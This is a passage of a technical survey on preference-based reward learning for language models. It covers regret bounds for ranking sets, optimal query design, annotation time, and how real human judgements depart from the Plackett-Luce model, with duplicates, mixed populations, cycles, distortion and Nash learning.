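up to logarithms and a term that shrinks like 1/T. To see where m comes from, let wₜ be the uncertainty about the reward difference between the best answer and the answer the final policy would give. The chosen set scores at least as high as any pair, so wₜ² is at most of the order of its score. The information gained in a round is about m times the score. With d features, total information is at most of order d, up to logarithms, because repeated questions about the same features add less and less. The sum of wₜ² is therefore at most about d/m, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the sum of wₜ is at most about √(Td/m). The error in a reward difference is about √d times wₜ. Averaging over T rounds gives the bound.

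Going from pairs to sets of ten reduces the bound by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, as much as having five times as many rounds would. Earlier bounds became worse with longer rankings. Zhu and colleagues' bound for existing data grows with the square of the length, and two others grow with its cube. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order d/(m√T), which leaves open whether larger sets could help by more than a factor of √m.

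The bound describes only very long runs. The term that shrinks like 1/T contains a factor of e^(6B), where B limits the size of the reward coefficients. With five features, sets of five and B = 1, this term stays larger than the other term for the first 20 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. So the experiments are better evidence than the theorem for what happens at realistic sizes.

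In simulations with 100 prompts, 100 possible answers and five features, the gap after 200 rounds fell steadily as the maximum set size rose from 2 to 10. With sets of five, it was 0.02 when M-AUPO split rankings into pairs and 0.04 when it used the full likelihood. The best of three other methods reached 0.07 and 0.08, respectively. Splitting did better because choosing sets for the full likelihood requires an average over possible rankings, which the program could only approximate.

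Lee and colleagues also used 5,000 prompts from each of two datasets, TREC-DL and Nectar, with 2,048 features from a language model. Larger sets again gave better policies. With sets of three, the gap after 20,000 rounds was 0.22 on TREC-DL and 0.17 on Nectar, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for the next best method. A reward model supplied the rankings, so a set of seven was no harder to judge than a pair.

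### Optimal design

M-AUPO needs each ranking before it can choose the next set. With *optimal design*, a method from statistics, a developer chooses all the questions in advance and can send them to annotators at once. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a collection of prompts that each come with a fixed list of answers.

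For list i, Mᵢ is the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs of answers, where z is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. If annotators see list i with probability π(i), the information they provide is roughly proportional to Σ π(i)Mᵢ. The method chooses the probabilities that maximise the determinant of this matrix, which minimises the volume of the region in which the unknown coefficients could lie. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that this choice also minimises the greatest uncertainty about any list, and that at most d(d + 1)/2 lists need a positive probability, however many there are.

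In the earlier example of a greedy policy, all but one of the comparisons were about politeness, and the other was about invented quotations. The determinant for these two questions is the product of the probabilities of asking them, so the optimal design gives each question half the comparisons. The learner then finds out that invented quotations are bad about as quickly as it finds out that politeness is good.

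In simulations on 2,000 questions from Nectar with five answers each, the design needed 150 rankings to order the answers as well as the closest competitor did with 500. Part of that saving may come from the longer rankings, because the competitor split each list into pairs and asked about those. On a dataset from Anthropic with two answers per question, the design needed 300 comparisons instead of 1,000. Every method asked about pairs there, so the saving comes from choosing the right questions.

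Choosing sets from a large pool of answers is computationally harder, since 100 answers form 17 trillion possible sets of ten. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) introduces an algorithm called DopeWolfe that avoids checking them all. At each step, it samples some sets at random, finds the sampled set that would increase the determinant fastest and shifts some probability to it. The value of a set is a sum over its pairs, so the algorithm can calculate the 4,950 pair values once and reuse them for every set.

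With the same number of rankings, the learner ordered the pool better from sets of three than from pairs. Longer lists also helped when Thekumparampil and colleagues used rankings from the datasets instead of simulated ones. However, their error bound grows with the fourth power of the list length, and the bound of Mukherjee and colleagues grows with the sixth power. Both bounds rely on one by Zhu and colleagues, so the growth probably reflects a loose proof more than any harm from longer lists.

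### Regret in online learning from human feedback

Recent work on training language models online mostly uses pairs, and often measures regret differently from all the measures so far. The objective J(π) is the policy's expected reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, as in the derivation of DPO. Regret is the sum of J(π\*) − J(πₜ) over the rounds, where π\* maximises J. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) uses this *KL-regularised regret* with a fixed reward and Bradley-Terry comparisons. It counts only the regret of the policy that writes the first of the two answers.

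*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that this kind of regret can be of order log T, even if the learner follows its current estimates and never explores deliberately. The penalty keeps every candidate policy close to the reference model, so the learner continues to sample a variety of answers. Regret grows this slowly because J is flat near its maximum, so an error of size e in the estimated rewards lowers J only by an amount of order e². Errors shrink like 1/√t, so the loss in round t is of order 1/t, and the losses over T rounds add up to order log T.

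A policy can have low KL-regularised regret but high external regret. Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, one answer is worth 0.1 more than the other, and β = 0.1. The best policy under J gives the better answer with probability s(0.1/0.1) = 0.731. This policy has no KL-regularised regret, but it gives the worse answer in about 27% of rounds, so its external regret over a million rounds is about 27,000 units of utility.

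Without the penalty, the measure becomes ordinary regret in reward. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) covers both cases with a bound of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is √T at β = 0 and T^(2/3) at β = 1. All three papers assume fixed preferences, so their bounds don't apply to a user whose preferences change from round to round.

### The cost of ranking longer lists

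The results above are measured in rounds, but a developer pays for annotators' time. Two surveys differ on whether longer lists are harder to collect than pairs. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as a greater burden, while *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes them as similarly easy to collect.

How long a comparison takes depends largely on what people have to read. In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022), picking the best and worst of four short expressions took 30 to 40 seconds on average. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to a difficult query took 419 seconds. Also marking good and bad passages in both answers brought the total to only 455 seconds, which suggests that most of the time went into reading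 and understanding the answers.

If most of the time goes into reading the items, longer rankings save time. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* gives an example from the comparison of optimisation programs. Eight rankings of 12 programs require 96 runs and compare every pair eight times, whereas separate duels would require 1,056 runs. But the pairs within a ranking overlap, so if the programs are equally good, the eight rankings provide about as much information as 142 separate duels, not 528. The saving is then about threefold rather than elevenfold.

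The following table applies the same reasoning to long answers, which take 419 seconds per duel. It compares two ways the time to rank them might grow, assuming the answers are about equally good.

| Answers ranked | Time for duels of equal value | Ranking time if it grows with the number of answers | Ranking time if it grows with the number of pairs | Rise in temperature that cancels the saving |
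|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 minutes | 10 minutes | 21 minutes | 25% |
| 5 | 38 minutes | 17 minutes | 70 minutes | 47% |
| 10 | 99 minutes | 35 minutes | 314 minutes | 68% |

Ranking five answers halves the annotator's effort if they read each answer once and remember it, but nearly doubles it if they reread the answers for every pair. For long answers, the actual effort probably falls between the two, and is closer to that of rereading for every pair when there are ten answers than when there are three.

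Choosing informative comparisons can also make each one slower. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) used a sorting algorithm to pick pairs of medical images. To order 50 images, annotators needed about 210 comparisons instead of 1,225. But the expert took 3.17 seconds per pair instead of 1.23, probably because a sorting algorithm pairs similar images more often. The total time therefore fell only by a factor of 2.4, from 25.1 to 10.6 minutes, although the number of comparisons fell nearly sixfold. M-AUPO also gives more weight to pairs whose outcome it can't predict, so its savings in rounds may overstate its savings in time.

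Longer lists may also make people less careful, which corresponds to a higher temperature in the Plackett-Luce model. The information in a ranking falls with the square of the temperature. The last column of the table shows how much noisier people's judgements could become before a ranking lost its advantage, if ranking time grows only with the number of answers. For five answers, a 47% rise in temperature would be enough. The experiments on M-AUPO and optimal design could not detect this effect because they took their rankings from a model or from a fixed ordering of the whole pool.

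## Where human judgements depart from the Plackett-Luce model

The savings from longer rankings, like most of the results on reward models, assume that people follow the Plackett-Luce model. Under this model, people treat near-copies of an answer as separate options, share the same utilities, have no cyclic preferences and judge every comparison with the same noise. Real judgements depart from all four assumptions. How much this matters depends on the form of the feedback and on whether the goal is to win comparisons or to raise utility.

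### Near-duplicate answers

Suppose a person likes answers A and B equally and must choose among A, B and a lightly reworded copy of A. Under the Plackett-Luce model, they would choose B a third of the time. A real person would more plausibly choose B half the time and each version of A a quarter of the time. Adding the copy would then change the odds of A against B from 1:1 to 1:2, which the independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out.

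Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that a reward model can score the wrong answer higher when similar answers split the vote. In their example, 60% of people like one style of answer, 40% like another, and nobody cares about differences within a style. If people choose from two answers in the popular style and one in the other, the two popular answers get 30% of the choices each and the third gets 40%. A Plackett-Luce reward model fitted to these choices gives the less popular style the higher score.

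The table below extends the example to people who rank all three answers. Each person ranks answers in their preferred style first and orders answers in the same style at random.

| Feedback | Loss | Score advantage of the popular style |
|---|---|---|
| Duel between the two styles | Bradley-Terry | +0.41 |
| Best of three | Plackett-Luce | −0.29 |
| Full ranking of three | Bradley-Terry on all pairs | +0.41 |
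| Full ranking of three | Plackett-Luce | +0.69 |

Full rankings give the right order with either loss, although the Plackett-Luce loss exaggerates the gap. The error comes from recording only the winner, and it would also affect Saha and Gopalan's algorithms for winner feedback, which compare two arms using only the rounds that one of them won. In the example, the algorithms would estimate that the less popular answer beats each of the others in 57% of duels, when it loses 60%.

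The error grows as the popular style takes up more of the set. If a language model writes 80% of its answers in the popular style and people pick the best of four, the reward model gets the order wrong whenever the popular style has less than 66% support.

Xu and colleagues tested this with answers to a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who wanted a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. They chose an answer by GPT-4 in about 70% of cases, both in pairs with one answer from each model and in sets of four with one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A reward model trained on the pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, but one trained on the sets of four did so in fewer than half. The test used only one prompt and simulated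 annotators, so it shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

Comparing answers in pairs doesn't prevent this problem for every method. *Inclusive learning* trains a policy to produce each kind of answer about as often as people prefer it, and uses the log-probability of an answer as its score. If there are 10 ways to write in the popular style and 100 ways to write in the other, and the comparisons require each popular answer to be 1.5 times as likely as each of the others, a policy that fits the comparisons produces the popular style only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase them.

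Even an ordinary reward model trained on pairs is sensitive to copies, because its scores follow the Borda score, which depends on the pool of opponents. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) give each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then split the weight of one region instead of counting twice. They weight each comparison by the product of its two answers' weights, which amounts to using a weighted Borda score, and prove that adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes the fitted rewards.

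The paper tested both methods on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared about food, art or romance. Adding near-copies to the data changed the topic that the standard reward model scored highest from romance to art, while the weighted version hardly changed. The paper notes that this example does not show how often near-copies cause problems in practice. Developers can avoid much of the problem by removing near-duplicates before asking for comparisons.

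### People with different utilities

A population can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if every member follows it. In the earlier cycle, three groups of users had different rankings, and no single set of utilities could reproduce their combined preferences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the annotator is and what instructions they received. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to such data orders answers by Borda score rather than by average utility. A model fitted to all pairs from complete rankings also orders answers by Borda score.

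In one example, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of students and raises it by 1 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 0.12. At a temperature of 1, the answer that mentions the grant wins 53% of comparisons, because students with little at stake choose almost at random. At a temperature of 0.1, choices are more consistent and the same answer wins only 42%, so the reward model learns to score it lower. More consistent annotators can therefore make the result worse, because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

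Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, calculate how much weight each person gets in a reward model that is linear in its features. If the feature differences between the compared answers are normally distributed, the fitted coefficients are proportional to a weighted average of people's true coefficients. Each person's weight is the variance of their choice, p(1 − p), averaged over comparisons, where p is the chance that they pick a given answer. People with strong preferences choose more predictably and so get less weight, which means that doubling the strength of someone's preferences less than doubles their influence.

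Aouad and colleagues propose a loss that counts the comparisons the scores get wrong, instead of using their likelihood. If any set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair, minimising this loss finds one. When people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so this *sign estimator* recovers the right order. In a simulation with digital copies of real users, whose utilities were not assumed to be symmetric, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons. But it would not help the low-income students. Their utilities are far from symmetric, and if everyone's vote reflects their true preference, the majority votes against the grant at either temperature. At a temperature of 1, the estimator would include the grant only because the noise happens to preserve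 some information about stakes.

Human data contain such hidden differences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favours sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favours sparing lawful, high-status people such as doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. A third has the remaining 15%. A single ranking would hide the conflict between the two larger components. Noise that is correlated between comparisons can produce similar data, so the mixture is only one possible explanation.

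Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, without trying to recover the hidden groups. A wide distribution is a sign of disagreement. On a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether an answer avoided harm, the model detected the conflict between the two goals. Penalising answers with uncertain scores also made it much less likely to prefer answers that comply with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. However, a wide distribution alone does not show which group has more at stake.

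### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss from mixed preferences by *distortion*. This is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy a method produces, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no loss. External regret is instead the difference between the benchmark's utility and the learner's.

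If each person makes one comparison and there are many answers, every method has a distortion of at least D = 1/(2τ tanh(1/(2τ))), where τ is the temperature. This is the inverse of the utility fraction given earlier for von Neumann regret. D is 1.08 at τ = 1 and 5 at τ = 0.1.

The proof uses a set of answers in which one is much better than the rest. At a temperature of 0.1, suppose 4.8% of people value the first answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the first at 0 and all others at 0.01. The two groups' preferences cancel out, so every duel is even. The first answer has an average utility of 0.048, about five times that of any other, but no method can identify it from single comparisons.

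| Method | No restriction on the policy | Policy must stay close to a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model (RLHF or DPO) | At most D², and at least about 1/τ at low temperatures | Can grow exponentially in 1/τ, and has no finite limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |

Nash learning, which trains a policy towards a von Neumann winner, thus has the lowest possible distortion. At low temperatures D is about 1/(2τ), so when the policy is unrestricted, the worst-case distortion for reward models is at least twice that for Nash learning.

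The exponential loss arises when most comparisons involve an answer that the policy can hardly ever produce. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c, and the temperature is 0.1. Almost everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1 respectively, but the other 0.02% of people value b at 1 and the rest at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often than a because of the few people who value it. If nearly all comparisons are against c, the reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference model also almost never produces c, the policy has to choose between a and b. Training pushes it towards b, whose average utility is 0.0002, when a would have given 0.1. Nash learning avoids this because it compares the policy with alternatives that the policy could produce.

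These bounds assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that every person follows the Bradley-Terry model at the same temperature, and that the policy can be optimised separately for each prompt. The limit of D for all methods can fail if each person makes several comparisons. Gölz and colleagues extend it to this case only for methods that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other answer.

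The bounds also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. When the temperature τ is low, the top-ranked model could be less useful on average than another by a factor of about 1/τ. Gölz and colleagues are particularly concerned that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking can depend heavily on which pairs people compare.

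Measured losses are much smaller than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person and measured distortion on people left out of training. They looked at six overlapping groups, such as people with children and people who work from home, and compared each group's result with the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group.

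The study's method, GLHF, keeps one mixture of coffees for each group and combines them for people who belong to several. When comparisons always followed the ratings, its distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving all four coffees equally often. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. At a temperature of 0.25, GLHF's distortion in the worst-off group was 1.09, far below its theoretical limit of 2.07. The results are encouraging for services that know something about their users, but the study has only four options and assumes that a point on one person's rating scale is worth as much as a point on another's.

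### Cycles

A reward model, like any fixed set of utilities, cannot represent a cycle of preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that any set of answers with a cycle also contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough to tell whether a reward model can represent the majority preferences.

Most evidence on cyclic preferences within one person comes from small experiments with gambles. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some of his eight subjects had intransitive preferences, even after allowing for chance. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) combines his data with a later replication and classes 9 of the 26 people as maximally rational, with the rest deviating to different degrees. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), the share of subjects who violated transitivity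 in at least one of five lottery triples fell from 25% to 12% as they repeated the choices, so many of the early violations were probably mistakes or near-ties rather than stable cycles.

Disagreement between people is a more likely source of cycles in pooled data. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which 31 people chose between foods. It describes a violation in the group's choices that could arise even if everyone had consistent preferences and chose the food they preferred from each pair 87% of the time. For example, if three equally large groups had the rankings from the earlier cycle, each food would beat the next with probability 0.62.

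Similar patterns appear in language models, which increasingly replace human annotators. Chawla and colleagues asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. For nearly every combination of model and task, they rejected strong stochastic transitivity, which any single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise must satisfy. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

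Controlling for option order and prompt wording did not remove the violations. A mixture of several orderings usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering. However, some of these orderings reflect confusion about facts rather than values. In the population task, one model placed Denver third among 50 cities under some of its orderings and 41st under another.

Cycles may become less common as models improve. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation across 20 models of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Part of the trend comes from weaker models that favour whichever option appears in a certain position. Without the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60.

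How researchers count cycles also affects the results. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that if two judges both prefer A to B and B to C, a simple count treats one who prefers A to C with probability 0.49 the same as one who never does. The paper therefore also measures the size of the deviation. Size matters because a learner choosing among nearly equal answers in a cycle loses little utility whichever it picks, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the cleaning of a large preference dataset, reports that inconsistent labels tend to cluster around near-ties and misleading surface features.

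### Nash learning and self-play

Some methods allow for cyclic preferences and train a policy to win comparisons without assigning utilities. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer to the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that the first answer beats the second. This model takes both answers as input, so it can represent cycles. At the Nash equilibrium, neither policy can improve its chance of winning by changing. Without a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner.

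As in other repeated games, simple self-play may approach equilibrium only on average over time, and averaging the behaviour of many saved language models takes a lot of computing resources. In the Nash-MD algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the current policy competes against a blend of itself and the initial policy. They prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game when the algorithm can adjust each answer's probability directly, and they tested a neural-network version on text summaries.

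Swamy and colleagues introduced self-play preference optimization in 2024. A single policy produces several answers, and each answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats. Unlike in Sparring, one policy plays both sides of the game. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy on these rewards. Because the rewards measure an answer's success against the current policy, they change as the policy changes and are not fixed utilities.

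*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a basic self-play method may be unstable when policies have shared parameters, as in a neural network. The paper stabilises the updates by solving a series of easier games, each of which discourages large moves from the previous solution. With this change, the last policy converges with high probability.

Other papers change the preference model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each answer by a vector and computes a score s(y, y′) for each pair, with s(y′, y) = −s(y, y′). In a simple version, the vectors have length 1 and lie in the plane, and the score is the sine of the angle from one vector to the other. Three vectors 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability 0.70. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates a transitive part of the preferences from a cyclic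 part, so the model can keep a common scale of quality where one exists.

Evidence that language models need such methods is still limited. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* created its cyclic data by switching criteria between pairs, for example judging A against B on honesty and B against C on helpfulness. The results show that the model can learn cycles, but they don't measure how common cycles are in human feedback.

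A clearer advantage of a von Neumann winner is stability when the set of options changes. In a synthetic test in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a reward-based policy chose the majority's favourite of two options but switched to the other when a third was added to the data. A policy trained towards a von Neumann winner kept the majority's favourite. The majority's favourite does not always have the highest average utility. At a temperature of 0.1, a von Neumann winner would leave out the Pell Grant just as the reward model does, because both depend only on winning probabilities.

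### Uneven reliability

The basic Plackett-Luce model uses the same temperature for all annotators, questions and places in a ranking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports agreement rates of 81% on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones for human annotation, compared with 75% and 63% for annotation by language models. Reliability seems to depend on both the question and the annotator, although lower agreement can also mean that the answers were closer in quality or that people had different tastes.

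Choices can also become more consistent with practice. In the lottery experiment, subjects violated transitivity half as often in the last round as in the first, while spending less than half as long on their decisions. A temperature estimated from new annotators may therefore be too high for experienced ones.

Some judgements may not depend on utility. Chawla and colleagues add a probability α that the judge tosses a coin, because language models often refuse to choose or say that they are choosing at random. If α is 0.2, no answer can win more than 90% of its duels. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such data would give a gap of 0.78 temperature units when the true gap is 1, and 2.14 when it is 5. The order of two answers stays the same, but large gaps shrink much more than small ones. This uneven shrinking matters for external regret when the better answer changes from round to round.

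There is less evidence on whether noise varies between places in a ranking. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are noisier, but they did not base this on human rankings. If they are right, a developer can use only the top few places, or estimate a separate temperature for each place when many people rank the same answers.

### Asking for the strength of preference

Neither a better choice model nor a Nash equilibrium can recover information that people never gave. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ratings do better than comparisons here, because a reward model fitted to ratings by least squares converges to average utility even without data on who gave each rating. In the Pell Grant example, at any temperature, the ratings would favour mentioning the grant by an average of 0.12 if students' errors average to zero.

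The usual objection to asking people for scores is that they give them inconsistently. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that annotators often don't know how to put a number on the quality of an answer, even on a scale with only a few points, which is one reason they asked for amounts of money instead. They also point out that some earlier methods estimate the strength of preference with a reward model trained on comparisons. Such methods cannot add information about strength that the comparisons lack.

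Differences between personal scales are harder to correct. One annotator may use the whole range from 1 to 10 and another only 6 to 8, even if they feel equally strongly. Dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did with their amounts, corrects for this, but it also removes real differences between people who care a lot about most answers and people who care little about any. Differences within one person's ratings remain, so the ratings would still show that a student is indifferent to most advice but desperate for information about grants.

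Random errors in ratings average out. In the earlier two-world example, the average ratings would differ by only about 0.08. Even if each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 1, about 2,700 ratings would be enough to tell the worlds apart with roughly 95% confidence, which no number of single comparisons could do. But collecting more ratings would not correct a systematic error, such as a reluctance to give very low scores to dangerous medical advice that sounds polite.
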